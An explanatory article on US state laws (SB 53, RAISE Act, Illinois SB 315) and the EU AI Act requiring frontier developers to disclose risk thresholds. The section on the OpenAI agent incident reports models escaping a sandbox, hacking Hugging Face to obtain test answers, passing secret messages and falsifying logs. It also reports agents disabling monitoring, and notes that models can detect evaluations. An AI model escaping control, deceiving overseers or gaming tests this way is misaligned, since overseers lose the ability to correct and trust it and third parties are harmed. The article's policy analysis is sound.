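# Mandated disclosure of AI risk thresholds in the United States and the European Union

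## What a risk threshold is and how publishing one became law

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, or a proxy for it, at which an AI developer must act differently. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, use thresholds to define in advance when they would consider a model too dangerous to train further, release or run without extra protection. Companies began publishing thresholds voluntarily in 2023. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish how they define and assess them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which is one way to show compliance with the Act, are expected to set thresholds in the form of risk tiers. None of these rules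 sets a figure for how much risk is too much, so each developer chooses the level and then has to explain it to the public or to a regulator.

### From a level of risk to a safeguard

The most direct way to limit the risk from an AI model is to state how likely a harm may become and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reserves the term "risk threshold" for limits of this kind. In its hypothetical example, a company deploys a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. That figure would be a risk threshold if the company had set it beforehand as the most it would accept.

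Other dangerous industries also use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

To apply such a limit to an AI model, someone has to estimate the harm the model adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this by multiplying three quantities for each route to harm:

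expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They make the calculation once without AI and once with it, and the difference is the model's contribution. In a hypothetical case, ten groups a year try to release a pathogen, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills 100,000 people, so the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A model that doubled each group's chance would add 100 more. A developer with a ceiling of 50 added deaths a year could not release that model until its safeguards had halved that increase. Anterola and colleagues also multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for access limited to vetted customers. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and remove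 the protections.

Nobody has good values for these quantities. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any numerical floor. There is far more data on cybercrime, but even there, their starting estimate of yearly global damage, about $500 billion, has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Developers have therefore mostly used capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) records the one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was using in early 2025. A model would reach it if the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it. This threshold is a proxy for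 risk and doesn't specify a probability or a number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues point out that such a proxy omits how many people would want to misuse the model, how able they are, and how well prepared society is. They observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster but not how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

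A capability threshold defined in words still needs evidence that a model has reached it, and most of that evidence comes from tests. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls the relevant scores "indicative thresholds": performance levels, chosen in advance, which signal that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI assessed its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so still short of the threshold. The company has to judge how far a model's success on virology questions is evidence that it could help a novice make a weapon.

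That judgement is hard to check from outside. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. They also cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, in which case a reassuring score may understate the danger.

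A threshold triggers safeguards, or mitigations, such as filtering the model's answers, restricting who can use it, or protecting its weights from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic added the safeguards tied to its weapons threshold to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that they were needed. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Whether a developer waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold, or acts when it cannot rule that out, can matter as much as where it sets the threshold.

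Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide what probability and severity of harm it accepts, then model how a capability could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability threshold, because it is easier to evaluate. Starting from risk commits a company to a limit before it has a finished product and a reason to find the danger tolerable. It also lets the company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, since both can be measured in deaths or dollars. But a firm that must stay under a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low estimates, and any limit involves a moral choice about how much danger the benefits justify. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that choice.

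So far, companies have made the choice themselves, mostly without using numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk.

### The compute threshold

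Risk thresholds are easy to confuse with compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation used in training that determine whether a law applies to a model. The three state laws set the compute threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, to classify models as posing "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

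Training a model with more than 10^26 operations gives its developer legal duties, whether or not the model could help someone build a biological weapon. For the largest developers, those duties include explaining how they would find out whether it could. Koessler and colleagues accept compute as an initial filter because a company can measure it easily and forecast it before training, but they reject it as a basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The filter will miss some dangerous models. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

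### From company policy to statute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, were the early models for what the state laws now call a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out a developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three tied dangerous capabilities to extra safety measures and covered risks including weapons, cyberattacks and AI models acting autonomously.

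Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". As Koessler and colleagues note, companies could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or deployment setting. The commitments were voluntary, with no legal penalty for ignoring them.

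California tried to go much further the same year. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely and adopt safety protocols before training began, and to undergo annual outside audits. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in *California’s SB 53*, he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

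Newsom then asked three academics and policy researchers, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al.), published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on developers' knowledge because they know their models best, but outsiders must be able to check what developers claim. The report therefore paired public disclosure with third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and stated explicitly that transparency alone does not produce accountability.

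Wiener intended his next bill, SB 53, to implement those recommendations. In *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Anthropic supported it, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The version that passed reflects the "trust" half of the formula more than the "verify" half, since it does not require an independent audit. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

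New York reached nearly the same text as California by a less direct route. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, in a version that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article before its prohibition took effect and replaces it with one built largely on California's definitions and framework duty. Illinois used the same template in 2026 and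 added an annual independent audit, which California had left out.

The European rules came from a separate process. Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The article does not mention thresholds. They appear in the Code of Practice, which had extensive input from AI companies, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Developers can decline the Code, but they must still meet all of Article 55's requirements.

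### The rules and their dates

| Rule | Signed or published | In force | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 13 June 2024 | Act: 1 August 2024; Article 55 applies from 2 August 2025 | Binding; names no thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | No date of its own | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Binding and in force |
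| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in force |

The California starting date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), and the New York dates come from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

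The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write, follow and publish a framework, including thresholds, starts on 1 January 2028 under Section 10(a). Annual audits begin on that later date or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) give the same date for both duties.

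The start date for transparency reports, which developers publish with each new model, is less clear. The clause that requires them has no start date of its own, so the better reading is that it applies from January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's summary could be taken to put them in 2028 as well. In 2027, large developers would then have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. This would probably make little practical difference, because California already requires a framework from developers that meet the same compute and revenue tests.

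### Why legislators made disclosure compulsory

In finding (l) of SB 53's opening section, California's legislature explained why it made reporting mandatory (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, an archive copy of the statute). It credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". New York's legislature adopted the passage almost word for word.

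The evidence supports the complaint that the policies are inconsistent. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published safety policies and, according to Anterola and colleagues, found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks that differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often they call for testing, and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. Disclosure was also incomplete. In a 2024 index of major developers' openness, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, the average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about mitigations.

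Competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company with weak ones can claim to be as committed to safety as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to match its weak thresholds. Similarly, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says in its framework that the framework will reduce risk to society only if other developers provide similar protection.

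*The California Report* added a historical argument, drawn from industries that knew more about their products than they told the public. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives, because their argument depends only on companies having information that the public lacks.

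They also addressed the objections. Disclosure can expose security weaknesses or trade secrets, and in the United States a duty to publish can raise a First Amendment claim because the government is compelling a company to speak. They answered that the industry was still so opaque that it could reveal much more with little harm to those interests. This answer is persuasive for a general account of how a company sets its thresholds, but weaker for the details of a biological test, where the facts an outsider would need to check the result may be ones that nobody should publish.

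SB 53 does more to make disclosure mandatory than to standardize it. A large developer is now legally required to comply with the framework it publishes, which it could once have dropped quietly. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, as the Assembly committee noted, so two developers can define and test for the biological-weapons threshold differently and both satisfy the statute.

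## Which developers, models and harms the duties cover

The duty to publish thresholds falls on very few companies. Under the three state laws, a company must publish a framework only if it meets both a computing-power test and a revenue test, and the framework has to address only a defined set of very large harms. The EU has no revenue test and does not quantify the harms. Neither California nor the EU appears to have changed its test during 2026, but events that year showed that California's definitions can exclude both leading models and serious incidents.

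### The state test

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework with risk thresholds. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue cutoffs.

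A developer must count the computation used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from rewards for good answers) or other material modification it makes to an earlier model. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

The definition of "frontier developer" covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the test. It therefore excludes a small firm that downloads another company's very large model and adjusts it slightly, even though this rule counts the original model's computation toward the adjusted model's total.

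The revenue test counts sales but not investment, so a start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and still not be "large" if it had few customers. It would have to publish a basic transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to produce a framework, and so would not have to disclose its thresholds. A laboratory inside a large corporation could count as "large" even with few sales of its own, because the revenue of any company that controls it counts towards the total.

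### The EU test

Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects that argument, the rules still apply to the model.

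The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes high market impact, for instance, when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess the decision.

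The EU can use designation to cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but no California official can declare a model trained with less than 10^26 operations a frontier model. The Commission can also amend the EU's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, while California can change its threshold only by passing a new statute.

### A worked example

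Developers can estimate training computation before they begin, using a common approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text the model trains on. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for processing each token, and about four more for calculating how to adjust that parameter. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

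Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU compute threshold and 36% of the state threshold. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois would not treat it as a frontier model. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the state threshold after about 42 trillion. The model described here would also cross the state threshold if its developer used another 6.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning.

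The table applies both tests to four hypothetical models, each offered in California and the EU.

| Model and developer | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 operations; $2 billion revenue; no larger model | Not covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 2 × 10^26 operations; $100 million revenue | Basic transparency report and incident reporting, but no framework | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
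| 9 × 10^25 operations; $2 billion revenue; developer has also trained a model above 10^26 | Developer needs a framework, which need not apply to this model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 8 × 10^24 operations; any revenue | Not covered | Covered if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it |

The 9 × 10^25 case might look like a curiosity, but it appears to describe much of what one leading developer released in 2026.

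### Leading models below the state line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. His statement covers some models that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Many of the models used "considerably less", a phrase quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

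SB 53 counts initial training and everything that follows, so whether this puts the models outside the law depends on what Kaplan counted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN. It therefore matches the statute's count on those items.

If Anthropic built one model by continuing to train an earlier one, the statute requires it to add the earlier model's computation, but it is unclear whether Kaplan's totals do so. It is also unclear how California treats models trained on a larger model's output, because its definition doesn't mention the computation used to generate that data. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, includes the generation of synthetic data in the cumulative total. A company that trains a very large model and uses it to teach several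 smaller ones could therefore reach different totals for the smaller models under the two laws.

On the most natural reading, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" in California. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer as long as at least one of its models exceeded the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov guessed in the backslashN discussion that its larger Mythos and Fable models did. But most of the duties in SB 53 depend on whether the particular model is a frontier model. A large developer must publish a framework "that applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", and a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. California requires neither for a model below the threshold. It encourages but doesn't require developers to report safety incidents involving such models.

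Anthropic can still apply its framework to every Claude model, and its customers may expect it to. But for models below the threshold, doing so is again largely voluntary, which is the situation the legislature meant to end.

The legislature's findings anticipated a gap involving smaller companies and models behind the frontier, but Kaplan's figures concern frontier models from one of the largest developers. Governor Newsom came closer to anticipating this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In a passage quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that regulating only the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold.

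The gap will probably widen, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's post credits algorithmic progress and reinforcement learning for gains in capability. Nesov gives a hypothetical example in which a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods then make training three times as efficient. A developer could then match the model with 10^26 operations. The second model would be as dangerous as the first, but the state laws would not cover it, because they apply only above 10^26.

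### California's yearly review of the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "frontier model" is meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Kaplan's disclosure, published four weeks before the first deadline, is direct evidence that the current wording misses some of these models.

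The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

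Compute does well on the first two of these criteria, since a developer can do the sum above in advance, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Only Anthropic had the true number for its Opus 4 models. Nesov, an informed observer, had estimated that they took about 3 × 10^26 operations in initial training, which put them well inside the California definition. Nesov lowered the estimate after reading Kaplan's post, and some of the models were probably outside the definition.

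Other measures also have problems. Kaplan's post discusses pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits on how fast companies advance. Loss would capture efficiency gains that an operation count misses. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A legal definition based on loss would therefore leave out part of what makes a model dangerous, and laboratories rarely publish the figure.

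Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would cover more of these models, but also more companies. The technology investor David Sacks objected on that ground in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that used 10^25. He wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection has some force where compute is the only test, but less in California, where the $500 million revenue test would still exempt most start-ups from the framework duty.

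SB 53 also contains wording that would close the gap without changing the computation threshold. Its whistleblower chapter protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk from any "foundation model", regardless of how much computation was used to train it. If the framework duty used the same term, a large developer would have to cover all its general-purpose models, and the law would not apply to any additional companies. The drawback is that a developer would also have to address models too weak to be worth assessing, though its framework could cover those briefly.

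The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover as one of the choices California still faces.

### The harms that count in the states

A covered developer's thresholds have to address "catastrophic risk", which California defines by both the size of the harm and how it comes about. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

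- deaths and serious injuries that together number more than 50; or
- property damage and losses above $1 billion.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
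- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

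New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in a similar way, as the risk of mass casualties or about a billion dollars in damage from one incident of a listed kind. New York's original bill used the term "critical harm" and set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

Suppose an AI agent with no human supervision attacks a hospital group's network. Exactly 50 patients die or suffer serious injury, repairs and lost property come to $950 million, and the group's shares lose $3 billion in value. This would not meet California's definition, because the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the property loss is under $1 billion, the two figures can't be combined, and share losses don't count. If the agent attacked another hospital group a month later and seriously injured 30 more people, the developer could treat that as a separate incident.

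A case this close would seldom matter in a risk assessment, because a developer that foresees 50 casualties can hardly rule out 51, and a material risk of the worse outcome is enough. The list of conduct excludes much more. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that does $3 billion in damage. The property loss is three times the minimum, but none of the listed kinds of conduct seems to fit, because humans supervised the attack, no weapon of mass destruction was involved, and the model did what its users asked. California's list includes expert help from a model to a human attacker if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, but not if the help is with a cyberattack.

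### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

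The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, including making it much easier for malicious actors to obtain or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
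- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models may pose.

The criminal gang's attack counts as cyber offence, because that category includes making human attackers more capable. The hospital attack involves both cyber offence and loss of control, and the developer would have to consider it whether or not it expected more than 50 victims. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in California's list. A model that helped someone mislead millions of voters could pose a systemic risk in Europe without causing any injury or property loss that counts in California.

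This breadth creates uncertainty, because a European developer has to decide for itself what makes an impact "significant" or an attack "large-scale", and it may decide in its own favor. California's figures at least let an outsider check whether a developer has applied the right minimum, but they do little to settle how probable a catastrophe has to be before the risk is "material".

### The OpenAI agent incident

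In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked another company. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the test's answers. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

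The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later found in an independent report that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

This was a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, the sort of conduct SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk. Yet at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The definition that excluded it was that of a "critical safety incident", which a frontier developer must report to the office within 15 days of discovery. There are four kinds:

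- **Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.** Nobody is reported to have been hurt, so the incident fails here whatever the agents reached.
- **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** The conduct qualifies, but the harm would have to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Neither KQED nor Mission Local reports anything close to that.
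- **A developer loses control of a frontier model and death or bodily injury results.** OpenAI lost control of its models, but again without any reported injury.
- **A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** This requires no injury. But the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

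The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only to evaluations designed to prompt a model to deceive its developer. KQED explained the result partly by reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so the exclusion doesn't obviously apply unless the test was also meant to make them falsify their logs.

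The requirement of bodily injury or catastrophic harm therefore rules out three of the four routes, but there is a real argument that OpenAI should have reported under the deception clause. That argument depends on whether falsified logs and a successful escape show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute doesn't define. When Snow gave the state's view in his testimony, there was less public evidence of deception, because METR and Redwood didn't publish their findings until late August. The models would also have to meet the statute's definition of a frontier model, and Kaplan's figures suggest that a highly capable model may not have used more than 10^26 operations.

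A later disclosure fits the deception clause better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company in November. If the agents did this through deception in ordinary use, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Bonta's case rests on public nuisance and allegedly deceptive promises about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

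An incident that OpenAI did not have to report can still be relevant to what its framework must cover. "Critical safety incident" mostly refers to harm that has already happened, while "catastrophic risk" refers to harm that could happen. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An unsupervised attack on another company is strong evidence about that risk even when nobody is hurt.

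### Wiener's view and the case for narrow coverage

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was arguing that the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake. He told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident because there were several ways to trigger its requirements.

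The text of SB 1047 supports him. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured, and its examples included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. The state would still have had to show that the hack increased that risk, but this is much easier than proving a billion dollars of damage.

Defenders of narrow coverage make two arguments about different parts of the law. One concerns which developers are covered. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and Sacks's complaint about the federal draft rests on the same concern. This is a reasonable argument for the revenue test, but it doesn't justify the injury requirement for incidents, because OpenAI is neither small nor behind the frontier. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez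 (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law since the hack.

The other argument is about which events are worth reporting. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident to the state. If developers had to report every alarming test result, the office could miss the serious cases, and developers might test less aggressively. Newsom's office added that the law "was designed to be updated" as threats evolve, which is a fair point about a statute in its first year.

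A definition can filter out routine security problems without requiring an injury, for example by covering only events that increase the risk of catastrophe, as SB 1047 did. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The injury requirement works against that purpose because it excludes near misses, the only evidence available before a disaster. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's incident thresholds when it passed. California learned of the Hugging Face hack because the two companies chose to publish, and it cannot know how many similar escapes other developers have kept to themselves.

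## What the three US state laws ask developers to say about thresholds

A large frontier developer's duty to disclose its risk thresholds comes mainly from one 31-word clause, section 22757.12(a)(2) of California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois copied almost unchanged. The clause requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but it doesn't set a threshold or require a number. The better reading is that the company must also publish the thresholds themselves, though it is arguable that it need only describe how it arrives at them.

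### The clause phrase by phrase

The clause is one item on a list of ten, alongside mitigations, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" each item. Because the law uses the word "approaches", a company can describe how it sets thresholds without disclosing any of them. For example, it could explain that its safety team studies how attackers might misuse a model, proposes thresholds and sends them to the board for approval.

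A framework must describe "defining and assessing thresholds". Defining a threshold means deciding what a model would have to be able to do to reach it. "Assessing" could mean testing models against the threshold or reviewing whether the threshold is still a good one. The next item in the California Legislature's text supports the first reading, because it covers mitigations "based on the results of assessments" under the threshold clause, and the choice of safeguards depends on what a model can do. A framework should therefore explain both where the company sets its thresholds and how it determines that a model has reached one.

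The clause covers thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a company can choose its thresholds but must disclose the ones it actually uses. A company that published one set of thresholds and made its decisions by another could be making a misleading statement about its framework, which the law separately prohibits. The law is less clear about what a company must do if it relies on a written safety argument for each model instead of thresholds. Read literally, the clause would give that company nothing to describe. But the company would have trouble complying with the item on mitigations, which relies on threshold assessments.

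The thresholds have to help identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This wording points to capability thresholds rather than limits on expected deaths or damage. Under "could pose", a capability can qualify before anyone has shown that harm is likely. The definition of catastrophic risk is somewhat stricter because it covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". The company therefore has to make some judgement about likelihood, but it doesn't have to give a figure.

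It is less clear whether "could pose" stops a company from setting a threshold too high, but the clause probably sets no minimum level of caution. Suppose a company's only biological threshold is a model that can design, make and release a pathogen with no human help. A much weaker model could still give a novice expert-level assistance, which is one of the dangers the statute lists. California's attorney general could argue that this threshold fails to identify the capabilities the clause is about. The company could reply that it has to describe the thresholds it uses to identify those capabilities, however well or badly they work, and this reading fits the wording better.

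The last words allow "multiple-tiered thresholds", such as a high level that triggers extra safeguards and a critical level that stops development. Tiers are optional in all three states, whereas the EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable tiers.

### What a developer can leave out

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any of the items in the table. It is harder to tell which of them the law requires a company to disclose about its own thresholds.

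| Item | Must the company disclose its own? | Strength of this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Level of capability at which it acts | Probably | Arguable |
| A number | No, a description in words is enough | Certain |
| A probability of harm | No | Certain |
| A test score | Only if the score is itself the threshold | Arguable |
| Method of measurement | Some account of how it tests, in as much detail as it chooses | Arguable |
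| Reason for choosing that level | No | Nearly certain |
| A separate threshold for each listed harm | No, but its thresholds should probably cover every kind of harm | Arguable |

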